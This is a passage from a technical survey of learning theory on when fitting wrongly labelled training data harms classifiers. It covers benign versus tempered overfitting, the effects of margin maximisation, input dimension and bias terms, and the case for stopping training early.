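If d and n grow in a fixed ratio at a fixed noise rate, d/b stays constant, so by the lower bound the remaining error does not shrink to zero. Mallinar and colleagues call such overfitting tempered, not benign, though the error may be very small. Benign overfitting needs d to grow faster than the number of wrong labels.

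The result also requires a stronger signal than is needed when the data are nearly orthogonal. In the units of Karhadkar and colleagues, the cluster bound is useful once s is well above 1/√(nd), a threshold far below 1/b when d is much larger than n. The worked example with ‖μ‖ = 50 has s ≈ 0.00025, against 1/√(nd) ≈ 0.00003 and 1/b = 0.1. It falls between the conditions for benign and harmful overfitting in their theorems.

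Even a dimension d of order n is high for image data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so d/n is about 0.06, and none of these theorems applies to its raw images.

### Convolutional networks

Two papers on convolutional networks cover both sides of the transition between benign and harmful overfitting. Each input has two patches, one containing the label times a signal vector μ and the other containing Gaussian noise with variance σ² per coordinate. Each filter processes both patches, and the output weights stay fixed.

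*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with the activation max(0, z)^q, where q > 2, trained on data with no wrong labels. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). If n·SNR^q is large enough, the network reaches a small test loss. If n·SNR^q is small enough, the training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss stays above a positive constant.

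Whether the classifier predicts well depends on whether its filters learn the signal before they memorise noise. The more strongly a filter responds to a pattern, the larger the gradient it gets from that pattern, so its response grows at an increasing rate, and the filter learns whichever pattern first produces a large response. All n examples push a filter towards the signal, but only one example pushes it towards a particular noise patch. With initial weights of size σ₀, learning the signal takes a time of order 1/(σ₀^(q−2)‖μ‖^q), and memorising a noise patch takes a time of order n/(σ₀^(q−2)(σ√d)^q). Memorising noise therefore takes about n·SNR^q times as long as learning the signal, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). For q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the two times are equal at an SNR of 0.1, up to logarithmic factors.

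In the benign case, the network learns the signal without memorising any noise patches. This is possible only because the labels are correct. A wrong label contradicts the signal, so the network can fit it only by memorising noise.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added flipped labels and used the ordinary ReLU. The transition now occurs when n‖μ‖⁴ is of order σ⁴d:

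- above a constant multiple of σ⁴d, the error against fresh noisy labels is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d));
- below a smaller multiple, it is at least p + 0.1, which means a clean error above 10%.

With ReLU, the network's responses to the signal and to a noise patch both grow at a steady rate, so it learns both at once, as the average classifier does. The loss also falls at roughly the same speed for every training example, so the flipped examples do not gain extra influence.

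The threshold is the same as in the cluster bound. In the worked example, where σ = 1, the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d is 62.5 for ‖μ‖ = 50 and 0.006 for ‖μ‖ = 5. A convolutional ReLU network and a linear classifier have the same threshold, which suggests that the ratio reflects the data more than the architecture. However, the conditions are just as strict, since the dimension must exceed order n² and the noise rate must be below an unspecified constant. The guarantee holds for a number of steps polynomial in the other quantities, so it does not describe the limit of infinite training.

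### Boundaries that are not linear

In all these examples of benign overfitting, a linear rule separates the clean classes. No linear rule separates two Gaussian classes that have the same mean but different covariances. In one dimension, let both classes have mean 0, with variance 4 for class A and variance 1 for class B. The Bayes-optimal (best possible) rule predicts A when |x| is above about 1.36 and has an error of 34%. A linear classifier without a constant term is wrong half the time, because x and −x are equally likely in each class and it gives them opposite labels.

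Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, compared trained networks with the Bayes-optimal rule for these mixtures. The rule predicts class A when xᵀQx + c > 0, where Q is the inverse covariance of B minus that of A, and c is a constant. A two-layer network that squares the input of each neuron can represent this rule exactly if it has at least as many hidden neurons as the data has dimensions. Cohen and colleagues trained one with 100 hidden neurons on 200,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Its outputs had nearly the same distribution as those of the optimal rule, and its accuracy was 91.3% on the training data and 91.1% on test data. The network therefore learned a sensible boundary and left the training examples on the wrong side of it unfitted, rather than interpolating the data.

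In another run, the two covariances had the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which makes the classes much easier to tell apart. The network fitted all 100,000 examples and had a test accuracy of 99.9%. Cohen and colleagues then solved the KKT conditions numerically, assuming that all multipliers are equal, and again got close to the Bayes-optimal rule. This assumption is natural when the dimension far exceeds the number of examples, but here there were 1,000 examples per dimension, and they acknowledge that the assumption ignores this ratio. The experiments show that networks can find the right curved boundary from plentiful data, but they do not test benign overfitting because none of the labels were made wrong.

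*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers data in which a small constant fraction of the labels are wrong. The positive class has clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative class has clusters at μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, and with high probability training goes through two stages.

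1. After a single step, the network fits every training label, but its clean test error is close to 50%. Averaged over many neurons, its output is approximately a multiple of (Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x. This is the average classifier again, which memorises the training set as before, but the opposite clusters of each class cancel and leave almost no signal.
2. From about n^0.01 steps up to √n steps, the network still fits every training label, and its clean error is below exp(−c n^2.01) for some constant c.

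The second stage depends on the kink in ReLU, because an example changes only the neurons that are active on it. At the start, a neuron with a positive output weight is active on slightly more examples from one of the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ than from the other. Training turns the neuron towards that cluster, which makes it active on more of the cluster's examples, so the imbalance grows. The clusters at μ₂ and −μ₂ have negative labels, so training pushes the neuron away from whichever of the two it is active on more often, and that imbalance stays small. Neurons with negative output weights do the opposite. Researchers call such a late jump from chance to good test accuracy grokking.

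The assumptions require a very high dimension d. They are ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d and d ≥ C n²‖μ‖², which together imply that d is at least of order n⁵. For 100 examples, this is 10¹⁰, even before constants.

The proof needs all examples to have nearly the same weight in the gradient, and Xu and colleagues can guarantee this only for the first √n steps. Their result is therefore not about large margins, and they leave open what happens later.

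XOR data in such high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so the theorem on nearly orthogonal data implies that gradient flow on a leaky ReLU network converges to a network with a linear decision boundary through the origin. Every such boundary has a clean error of exactly 50% on XOR clusters, because x and −x have the same clean label and the classifier gives them opposite ones. The maximum-margin solution for a leaky ReLU network therefore predicts no better than chance on these data, even if every training label is correct. This argument does not apply to ReLU networks, whose KKT points need not have linear boundaries.

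## How do input dimension and bias terms change the damage from fitting wrong labels?

A linear boundary through the origin fails on XOR clusters and also on a simpler task where every clean label is +1. Kornowski and colleagues used this task to study how the damage from wrong labels depends on input dimension and bias terms. Noise flips each training label to −1 with probability p, and a two-layer ReLU network f fits all n labels. Training adjusts the output weights aⱼ, the hidden weights wⱼ and the biases bⱼ, so all three count towards the norm. Any positive constant function classifies every clean example correctly, and the clean test error is the probability that f(x) ≤ 0 on a fresh input.

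### One-dimensional inputs

When the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, overfitting is tempered. With a large training set, every local minimum of the margin problem has a clean error of order p. For KKT points in general, the clean error is only known to lie between order p⁵ and order √p. Neither result depends on the width of the network, as long as it is wide enough to fit the labels.

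The result for local minima follows from the shape of the output near a flipped example. If both neighbours of a flipped example have correct labels, the output must be at most −1 at the flipped point and at least 1 at the next point to the right. At a local minimum it equals −1 and 1 at these two points and follows a straight line between them, so it is negative on half of the gap. Kornowski and colleagues prove this by showing that, for every other shape the output could have, a small change to two neurons reduces the norm and keeps all scores at 1 or more.

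Between two neighbours with correct labels, the output at a local minimum is never negative, so the expected clean error is at most 1 − (1 − p)², the share of gaps with a flipped example at one end or both. The error is at least about p(1 − p)²/2, because a random input lies just to the right of an isolated flipped example with probability p(1 − p)², and half of these inputs get the wrong label. For p = 0.1, the expected clean error is between about 4% and 19%.

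In one dimension, if the norm leaves out the biases, the optimal functions that Drabik and colleagues described change sign at the midpoint between each pair of neighbours with different labels and nowhere else. The one-nearest-neighbour rule changes its label at the same points, so the two are the same classifier, and its clean error tends to p.

An arbitrary KKT point need not have this shape, so the lower bound of order p⁵ comes from longer runs of flipped examples. The proof uses a 2022 lemma by Safran, Vardi and Lee that the slope of the output at a KKT point increases in at most two places over a run of points with label −1. If the output rose to zero in all four gaps between five consecutive flipped examples, it would have to come down to −1 and go up again around each of the three middle points, which takes three increases in slope. The output must therefore stay negative throughout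 at least one gap. Five given neighbours all have flipped labels with probability p⁵, and a typical gap has length of order 1/n, so the gaps where the output stays negative have a total length of order p⁵.

The upper limit of order √p comes from counting label changes. On average, about 2p(1 − p)n pairs of neighbours have different labels, and a network with about that many neurons can fit the data. Safran and colleagues showed that the KKT points of much wider networks still belong to a class whose VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, is of the same order as this number of neurons. Classical theory bounds the test error by the square root of the VC dimension over n, which gives √p. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that uniform convergence arguments like this one can fail in high dimension, but in one dimension the bound is useful when p is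 small.

At p = 0.1, ignoring constants, the bounds on clean error for KKT points are 0.00001 and 0.32. Kornowski and colleagues conjecture that the networks that training finds have a clean error proportional to p.

In regression, the outcome in one dimension also depends on the loss function. According to Kornowski and colleagues, *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) found both tempered and catastrophic overfitting in minimum-norm networks that fit noisy real-valued targets, where the true function need not be constant. Classification probably differs because only the sign of the output matters, so a deep dip does no more harm than a shallow one of the same width. In regression the depth matters too, and some losses penalise it more than others.

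### Inputs on a high-dimensional sphere

Now suppose that the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with d much larger than n². A fresh input x is then nearly orthogonal to every training input. At a KKT point, the hidden weights are combinations of training inputs, so wⱼ · x is close to zero for every neuron. The output on a fresh input is therefore close to

Σⱼ aⱼ φ(bⱼ),

which is the network's output at the origin. If this baseline is clearly positive, the network predicts +1 almost everywhere, even though its output is −1 or less on every flipped training example.

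When few labels are wrong, a positive baseline also gives a larger margin. Let n₊ be the number of correct examples and n₋ the number of flipped ones. If the baseline is at most 1/2, the hidden weights must raise the score of each correct example, and Kornowski and colleagues prove that the squared norm is at least of order √n₊. If the baseline is large enough, only the flipped examples need corrections, and a squared norm of 9√n₋ suffices.

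A small calculation makes the construction concrete. Suppose that the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, and let s be the sum of xᵢ · x over the flipped examples. The two-neuron network

f(x) = φ(1 − s) − φ(s)

outputs 1 on every correct example, where s = 0, and −1 on every flipped one, where s = 1. On a fresh input, s is random with a standard deviation of about √(n₋/d), and the prediction is wrong only if s is at least 1/2. With 100 flipped examples and d = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.1, so about 3 in 10 million fresh inputs get the wrong label.

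The theorem assumes that p is below some constant and that d is at least of order n² log n, with a further logarithmic factor. The network must be at a KKT point but need not have exactly the maximum margin. Its squared norm may be up to c/√p times the smallest possible, for some constant c. This allowance matches the ratio of √n₊ to √n₋, so the fewer labels are wrong, the further the network may be from the maximum margin. For fixed n, the clean error then decays exponentially in d. The theorem also holds for Gaussian inputs and for inputs uniform on the unit ball.

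Bias terms play the role that the signal played in the cluster data, where the examples of a class shared a mean vector. Inputs on a sphere have only their label in common, and a bias term lets the network record it. Because bias terms add 1 to every inner product, the earlier theorems for nearly orthogonal data do not apply.

### Arbitrary KKT points

Gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point, which may have a much smaller margin than the best one. To cover every KKT point, Kornowski and colleagues need stronger conditions. For a network with m hidden neurons, they fix the output weights at +1 for half of the neurons and −1 for the other half, and they assume

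- a noise rate p of at most order 1/m²;
- at least order m training examples;
- a dimension d of at least order n⁴m⁴, times logarithmic factors.

The proof shows that a small baseline would contradict the KKT conditions. Suppose that the baseline is at most 1/4. Each correct example must still reach a score of 1, and the other examples contribute almost nothing because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so its multiplier λᵢ must be at least 1/(4m). The multiplier of a flipped example can be at most 2.5, because otherwise its score would exceed 1 and the KKT conditions would force the multiplier to be zero. At a KKT point, each bias is a signed sum of the multipliers of the examples on which the neuron is active. Adding them up gives a baseline of at least

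n₊/(4m) − 2.5 m n₋.

For small p, this is greater than 1/4, which contradicts the assumption.

These conditions are far from practice. The proof allows at most about n/(22m²) flipped examples, which for a network with ten neurons is about one wrong label in 2,200. With 2,200 examples, the proof requires an input dimension above 10¹⁹. The limit on flipped examples depends on m because the proof does not determine how many neurons are active on a given example and so assumes the worst case. Kornowski and colleagues regard this dependence as a limitation of their technique, and their experiments support this.

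### Networks without bias terms

Without bias terms, the output at the origin is always zero, so the network cannot have a positive baseline. In a network with two neurons, a single flipped training label causes a clean error of at least one half. One neuron must have a negative output weight to fit the flipped example. The other neuron is inactive on half of the sphere, so the output cannot be positive there. This holds for any weights that fit the data, however they were found.

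For a network with m neurons, the same reasoning gives a clean error of at least 2^(−m), because all the neurons with positive output weights are inactive together with at least this probability. The bound is about 0.1% for ten neurons and negligible for a thousand, so it does not rule out benign overfitting in wide networks. However, Kornowski and colleagues also construct a bad KKT point that exists in any sufficiently wide network. For exactly orthogonal inputs with k flipped labels, its clean error is at least 1/2 − 2^(−k). The network has one positive neuron for all the correct examples and a separate negative neuron for each flipped one.

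The largest margin does not solve the problem either. For orthogonal inputs of length 1, the KKT conditions and the norm can be worked out by hand. As before, let r be the sum of xᵢ · x over the correct examples, and let s be the same sum over the flipped ones. The table compares three networks that fit 1,000 such examples, 100 of them flipped, in 10,000 dimensions.

| Network | Squared norm at margin 1 | Fresh inputs with f(x) < 0 | Fresh inputs with f(x) = 0 |
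|---|---|---|---|
| With bias: φ(1 − s) − φ(s) | 40 | 0.00003% | 0% |
| No bias, largest margin: φ(r) − φ(s) | 80 | 30% | 25% |
| No bias, one neuron per flipped example: φ(r) − Σ φ(xᵢ · x) | 260 | 90% | 0% |

The largest-margin network without bias terms has a positive output on only 45% of fresh inputs. Adding neurons does not change this network, because φ(r) − φ(s) is the unique solution at any width. The KKT point with one neuron per flipped example is correct on fewer than half of fresh inputs, because its 100 negative neurons each respond to half of them and their combined response usually exceeds that of the positive neuron.

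Leaky ReLU networks without bias terms fail here even when no labels are flipped. As on the XOR clusters, their decision boundary in the limit of training is linear and passes through the origin, so they misclassify exactly half of all inputs.

Bias terms help this much because the true rule is a constant, the only function a bias can represent by itself. In tasks with two balanced classes, a large baseline does not help a network. For the linear classifiers in the previous section, adding a constant term led to an extra condition for benign overfitting. Kornowski and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend their high-dimensional proof to non-constant rules.

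### Experiments between one and many dimensions

This work started from an experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, who trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on points from the unit sphere in ten dimensions, where the clean label was always +1. They varied the number of examples from 300 to 360,000 and the share of flipped labels from 0 to one half. They stopped each run when the squared error on the training set fell to 10⁻⁴, and averaged the results over five runs. The clean error was almost proportional to the noise rate, and it did not go to zero as the training set grew, even though the network only had to learn a constant function.

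Kornowski and colleagues extended this experiment to higher dimensions. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples, using the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.1. Each run lasted 20,000 epochs, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds at each noise rate from 5% to 50%. Every network fitted all its training labels.

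As the dimension grew relative to the number of examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign. In low dimension, the clean error rose roughly in proportion to the noise rate. In high dimension, it stayed near zero at low noise rates, but at noise rates close to one half it was clearly above zero even in the highest dimensions. One reason may be that the two classes of training labels are almost equal in size at those noise rates. In the orthogonal example, a positive baseline reduces the norm because n₋ is smaller than n₊, and this reduction disappears when they are equal.

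Two-layer networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave nearly the same curves on 500 examples in 250, 2,000 or 10,000 dimensions. A three-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer behaved much like them. Benign overfitting appeared at dimensions well below the theorem's n² log n, which is above 1.5 million for 500 examples even without the constant.

These experiments vary the dimension while keeping the number of examples fixed. Mallinar and colleagues define the three kinds of overfitting by what happens when the dimension stays fixed and the training set keeps growing, which these experiments do not test. A network whose overfitting looks benign with 500 examples in 10,000 dimensions might therefore be tempered as the number of examples grows.

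### A growing training set in a fixed dimension

Mallinar and colleagues calculated how the damage depends on the dimension in this limit for kernel regression that fits noisy real-valued targets exactly with the smallest possible norm. The damage depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how easily the kernel fits functions of increasing roughness. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α) with α > 1, the test error tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and also the error of the best possible predictor. For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of ReLU networks, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. The excess error is then σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance for d = 10.

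Overfitting with these kernels is thus tempered in every fixed dimension, and it becomes milder as the dimension grows. The calculation relies on a non-rigorous approximation from statistical physics, though its predictions agreed with experiments on up to thousands of examples. The theory describes neural networks only when training stays close to the linear approximation around their initial weights.

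High dimension can also hide how a method behaves as the training set grows. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, so exact fits with this kernel overfit catastrophically in the limit of infinite data. But on a sphere of dimension 1,000, Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to a million training examples.

Suitable initial weights and biases can make overfitting benign in a fixed dimension. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves this for regression with the squared loss. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in d ≥ 2 dimensions, and gradient flow trains the hidden weights and biases of a ReLU network. A small share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights. The others start with a negative bias, chosen so that each is active only on a tiny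 cap of the sphere around a random centre. The caps shrink as the number of examples grows, until each of these neurons is typically active on at most one training input.

The Gaussian neurons then approach the solution of ridge regression, which penalises the norm and so averages out much of the noise. The local neurons fit the remaining error at each training point with a narrow spike. The typical size of the spikes on a fresh input is at most √(n a^(d−1)), where a is twice the radius of a cap. With the radius that Park and colleagues choose, this bound falls like 1/√n. The excess error over the best predictor therefore tends to zero as n grows, both late in training and in the limit where the network fits every target exactly.

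Park and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with the kernel that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. In three dimensions, the average excess error fell from 14.3% of the noise variance with 250 examples to 0.55% with 4,000. For finite networks trained on n examples, the guarantee requires a width of at least order n⁸, or 10¹⁶ for 100 examples, and a training time that grows like n³, even when the true function is easy for the Gaussian neurons to represent.

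This result is consistent with the tempered results in low dimension because the network does not minimise its norm from scratch. Park and colleagues prove that, with any fixed kernel, a predictor that fits the noise needs a norm of order at least √n. Their network avoids a fixed kernel by starting with neurons that are already narrow. Under the squared loss, training converges to finite weights close to the initial ones, so the neurons stay narrow. The theorem does not cover the logistic loss, under which the weights grow without bound, so this work does not establish whether the spikes would survive.

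### Does margin maximisation explain the results?

Some methods with no preference for a large margin also overfit in a tempered way. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study one that replaces training with a uniform random draw from all bounded weight settings that fit the training data. They assume that a much smaller network can compute the true function, and they let an adversary corrupt some of the targets. If a constant share ε of the targets is corrupt, a random network of width W differs noticeably from the true function on at most a share of order Wε of fresh inputs, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the smaller network.

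The reason is that a large volume of the large network's weight settings behaves like a small network that computes the true function, with a narrow spike added at each corrupt point. This small network fits the data, and if some of the large network's weights copy it, most of the others can take any value without affecting the output. By contrast, a setting that is wrong on a share t of fresh inputs is unlikely to fit all the uncorrupted examples, and the probability that it does falls exponentially in t times their number.

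Madhow and Wang prove only an upper bound, so a random network may do better. The bound is also loose: ignoring the other factors, it exceeds 1 for a network of width 100 once 1% of the targets are corrupt. It holds at a particular sample size, with a depth proportional to that size, and grows slowly if the sample becomes much larger. It shows that some resistance to wrong labels does not depend on gradient descent, but it does not prove that the overfitting is tempered in the limit.

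For classification, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks with binary weights that fit noisy labels perfectly. The paper also cites a proof by Manoj and Srebro that the shortest computer program fitting noisy data is tempered. None of these methods uses a loss with an exponential tail or maximises a margin, so a clean error that grows with the noise rate is weak evidence of margin maximisation. For example, training in the ten-dimensional experiment of Mallinar and colleagues stopped when the outputs were close to ±1, long before the weights could grow as the margin theorems describe.

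The effect of margin maximisation can depend on the input dimension. In one dimension, it causes much of the damage. A network could fit an isolated flipped example with a dip much narrower than the gaps on either side. Making every such dip k times narrower would cut the clean error by about a factor of k, but it would also make the slopes k times as steep. The squared norm, excluding the biases, would then be about k times as large, and the margin would shrink by the same factor. The largest-margin networks that fit the labels therefore have the widest dips. In high dimension with bias terms, maximising the margin instead favours a positive baseline, which the task requires.

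Nikolaou describes the difference without referring to margins. All classifiers that fit the same noisy labels store the same amount of noise, but they can express different amounts of it. He measures how much they express by how much the prediction at a fresh input varies from one training set to another. In his experiment with five interpolating classifiers, this measure ranked their errors correctly. A network with a positive baseline expresses almost no noise because nearly every training set leads to the same prediction, while the one-nearest-neighbour rule expresses more because it predicts the label of a single training example.

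Kornowski and colleagues report clean errors but not margins, so their experiments cannot show how much margin maximisation contributes. Training for 100,000 epochs instead of 20,000 did not change their results. But the margin improves with the logarithm of the training time, which five times as many epochs increase by at most about 16%. A more informative test would compare trained networks with random networks of the same size that fit the same labels, and measure the normalised margin of both.

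## Is it better to stop before the large-margin limit?

A classifier that has fitted wrong labels can predict well and still predict worse than it did earlier in training. Theorems on benign overfitting show that, for certain kinds of data, the final classifier predicts well, but they do not compare it with earlier ones.

Under the logistic loss, stopping early can mean stopping before the classifier fits the wrong labels, or after it fits them but long before the margin is close to its maximum. Most of the theory concerns the first kind. The answer also depends on whether one wants probabilities from the classifier or only labels.

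### Probabilities in the limit

Under the logistic loss, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) is the predicted probability that x has the label +1. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this prediction and the true probability. As the weights grow without bound, the predicted probability tends to 0 or 1 on almost every input, so the calibration error does not tend to 0 if the labels are noisy.

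Suppose that the true probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w* · x)) for some vector w*, and that w* · x has a standard normal distribution. This noise is strongest near the decision boundary, unlike label flips at a constant rate. The table shows the effect of multiplying w* by a constant.

| Weights | Error on fresh noisy labels | Average logistic loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predicts 50%) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
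| w* | 32% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10w* | 32% | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 100w* | 32% | 19 | 0.11 |
| limit | 32% | ∞ | 0.12 |

Every positive multiple of w* gives the same labels and has the lowest possible error rate, but 10w* is worse calibrated than a classifier that always predicts 50%.

In their 2025 paper on early stopping, Wu and colleagues consider any sequence of weights that grows without bound while its direction converges. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs and the label model above, the logistic loss on fresh data tends to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant that depends on w*. Both results are caused by the length of the weights, so dividing the final output by a suitable constant would help without changing any predicted label. Rescaling does not affect error rates, so the comparison based on them is harder to dismiss.

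### A guarantee for stopped logistic regression

Wu and colleagues study inputs that vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit any labels. They show that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the best possible logistic loss as the number of examples grows, whenever w* · x has finite variance. The excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, so the error rate also approaches its optimum, and the calibration error tends to zero.

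The proof compares gradient descent with a fixed vector u. With a small step size η, every step t satisfies

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt),

where L is the training loss. Suppose training stops as soon as its loss is no higher than that of u. One step earlier the loss was still at least L(u), so the inequality gives ‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, and the weights are at most twice as long as u. As in the margin bounds, linear classifiers with short weights cannot fit random labels well, so their training loss is close to their loss on fresh data. If w* has finite length, u can be w* itself. Otherwise u keeps only the most important components of w*, and their number grows slowly with n.

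This stopping time depends on w*, which is unknown in practice, so the theorem's guarantee is for an optimally tuned stopping time, not for a usable algorithm. Practitioners use a held-out validation set to choose when to stop. Its labels can be noisy too, because the stopping time with the lowest error on noisy labels also has the lowest excess error. But validation loss and validation error may be lowest at very different times, as in the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues.

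### A lower bound for every interpolating classifier

Wu and colleagues also prove that interpolation can hurt accuracy. They assume that the label depends on only k directions, that n is at least of order k ln k, that the inputs vary in d directions, where d is of order n ln n, and that the noise level stays roughly constant. Under these assumptions, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error that shrinks extremely slowly with n.

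The argument has four steps:

1. Rescale the inputs so that they have variance 1 in every direction. Rescaling the weights to match leaves all scores, and therefore all errors, unchanged.
2. Split the weights into a part a along the k relevant directions and a remainder b. Because the labels are noisy, a alone gives a constant share of the training examples a score below −0.4‖a‖. This holds for all choices of a at once, since k is small compared with n.
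3. The remainder b has to correct all these scores. In the other directions the inputs are nearly orthogonal noise, and a vector of length 1 can raise the scores of order n such examples by at most order √(d/n). The length of b must therefore be at least of order √(n/d) times that of a.
4. This tilts the classifier away from w* by an angle of order √(n/d). The excess error grows like the square of the angle, because inputs that lie between the two boundaries have labels that are almost coin tosses.

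This gives an excess error of order n/d, or 1/ln n. The theorem states the larger bound 1/√(ln n), but the proof as written supports only 1/ln n, because its last inequality has √(n/d) where the calculation gives n/d.

Either rate means that an interpolating classifier needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error. At the rate 1/ln n, an excess error of 0.05 takes about e²⁰, or 500 million, examples, ignoring constants. For stopped gradient descent, the general guarantee gives an excess error of order n^(−1/4) when w* has finite length and the total variance of the inputs is bounded. At that rate, an excess error of 0.05 takes about 160,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound covers every interpolating classifier, so it still applies if training stops after the labels are fitted but before the margin converges.

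These results don't contradict benign overfitting, because an error that falls like 1/ln n still tends to zero, though slowly. The theorems on nearly orthogonal data also need d to be at least of order n² ln n, where n/d is tiny and the lower bound is almost uninformative. In the cluster model, few inputs lie near the boundary, so a small tilt does little harm, whereas Gaussian inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the maximum-margin classifier itself may stay above a constant, especially when the variances of the inputs decay quickly.

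They illustrate the difference with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The i-th coordinate has variance 1/i², and the first 100 entries of w* are 1 and the rest are 0. The excess logistic loss and excess error were both small at a suitable intermediate time and grew when gradient descent began to interpolate. This is a single simulated problem, and its dimension is below n ln n ≈ 6,900, so it does not test the lower bound directly.

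Stopping early has much the same effect as an explicit penalty on the weights. If the penalty is λ‖w‖²/2 with λ = 1/(ηt), the angle between the penalised solution and w(t) is at most 45°, and the ratio of their lengths stays between 0.585 and 3.415. This holds for any smooth convex loss and every t.

### Stopped ReLU networks

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved a similar guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks. They train only the hidden layer, with the logistic loss. The inputs have bounded length, and the probability of each label may depend on the input in any way. As the number of examples, the width and the training time grow together, the logistic loss on fresh data approaches the lowest that any function can achieve. The error rate also approaches its lowest possible value, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

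The proof again compares gradient descent with a fixed reference, here an infinitely wide network with random features. The trained network stays so close to its initial weights that it behaves almost like a linear model, so a bound for linear models applies. The number of neurons and steps needed depends on how well a simple reference network can match the true probabilities.

For arbitrary data the required width is enormous. In one version of the result, training on 10,000 examples requires a width of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ and about 12 gradient steps. Training ends before the network learns features and, if the labels are noisy, before it fits them all. The theorem therefore shows that stopping early can work, but not that training the same network for longer would give worse results.

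For one-dimensional inputs, Ji and colleagues also give a negative result about classifiers that fit every training label and do not change their prediction between neighbouring training points with the same label. If the true label probability varies continuously and is not confined to 0, 1/2 and 1, then with high probability every such classifier has an error above the optimum by at least some constant, however many examples there are.

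Label noise causes errors where two neighbouring training points both have wrong labels, because the classifier is then wrong on the whole gap between them. If the clean label is always +1 and noise flips each label with probability p, this happens in about p² of the gaps, or 1% for p = 0.1. A vote among the k nearest neighbours averages out the noise and reaches the optimal error when k grows like ln n, but it no longer interpolates the training data.

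Ji and colleagues do not prove that trained networks satisfy this condition. The largest-margin functions that Drabik and colleagues found satisfy it when the norm excludes the bias terms, because they change sign only between neighbours with different labels. So in one dimension, the large-margin limit can be worse than a well-chosen classifier from earlier in training, but this is weak evidence about high-dimensional inputs.

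### Learning the signal before the noise

Stopping early can only help if the network learns the general rule before it memorises wrong labels. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, found conditions under which this happens. They study a two-layer convolutional ReLU network trained with the logistic loss on the two-patch data described earlier, with some of the labels flipped. The data have signal vector μ and noise of variance σ² per coordinate.

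At the start, all examples have about the same weight in the gradient. The response to the signal grows in proportion to (1 − 2p)n‖μ‖², since the flipped examples reduce it, and the response to one noise patch grows in proportion to σ²d. If the first quantity is larger than the second, the network first fits all the correctly labelled examples and predicts the clean labels of the flipped ones. If training stops at that moment, the test error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for a constant C. The flipped examples are also easy to identify then, since their loss is above ln 2 and the loss of every correctly labelled example is below it.

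Later in training, the correctly labelled examples have small losses, and those with flipped labels dominate the gradient. The network then memorises the noise patches of the flipped examples until it fits at least a constant share of those examples.

This first stage does not exist for weaker signals. In the earlier two-cluster example with ‖μ‖ = 50, the average classifier immediately fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, so there is no earlier point at which to stop. Stopping early is also unnecessary, because the classifier's clean test error is almost zero.

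Han and colleagues prove that, after the loss has converged, the test error is at least half the flip rate. But each of their test inputs contains a noise patch from the training set plus some fresh noise. If that patch came from a flipped example, the network outputs the memorised label, which disagrees with the test input's own label about half the time. A completely new noise patch would be nearly orthogonal to all the memorised ones and would produce little response. The lower bound therefore applies to data in which irrelevant details recur, such as a familiar background in a photograph, and does not show that memorisation harms predictions on independent inputs.

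They also trained a VGG network, a deep convolutional model, to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped training images fell and then rose to 100%, as the theory predicts. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, but this does not show how much stopping early would have helped.

### Overfitting that starts later in larger networks

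Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe a similar order of events for regression with the squared loss. The margin theorems do not apply, since the network is trained to match particular values and there is no margin to maximise. The target is a function of one direction of a Gaussian input, plus noise. The number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of weights, and the network has m neurons whose output weights start small.

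- Up to a time that does not depend on m, the network learns the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, in some cases to the best possible value.
- For much longer, the training error falls slowly and the test error hardly changes.
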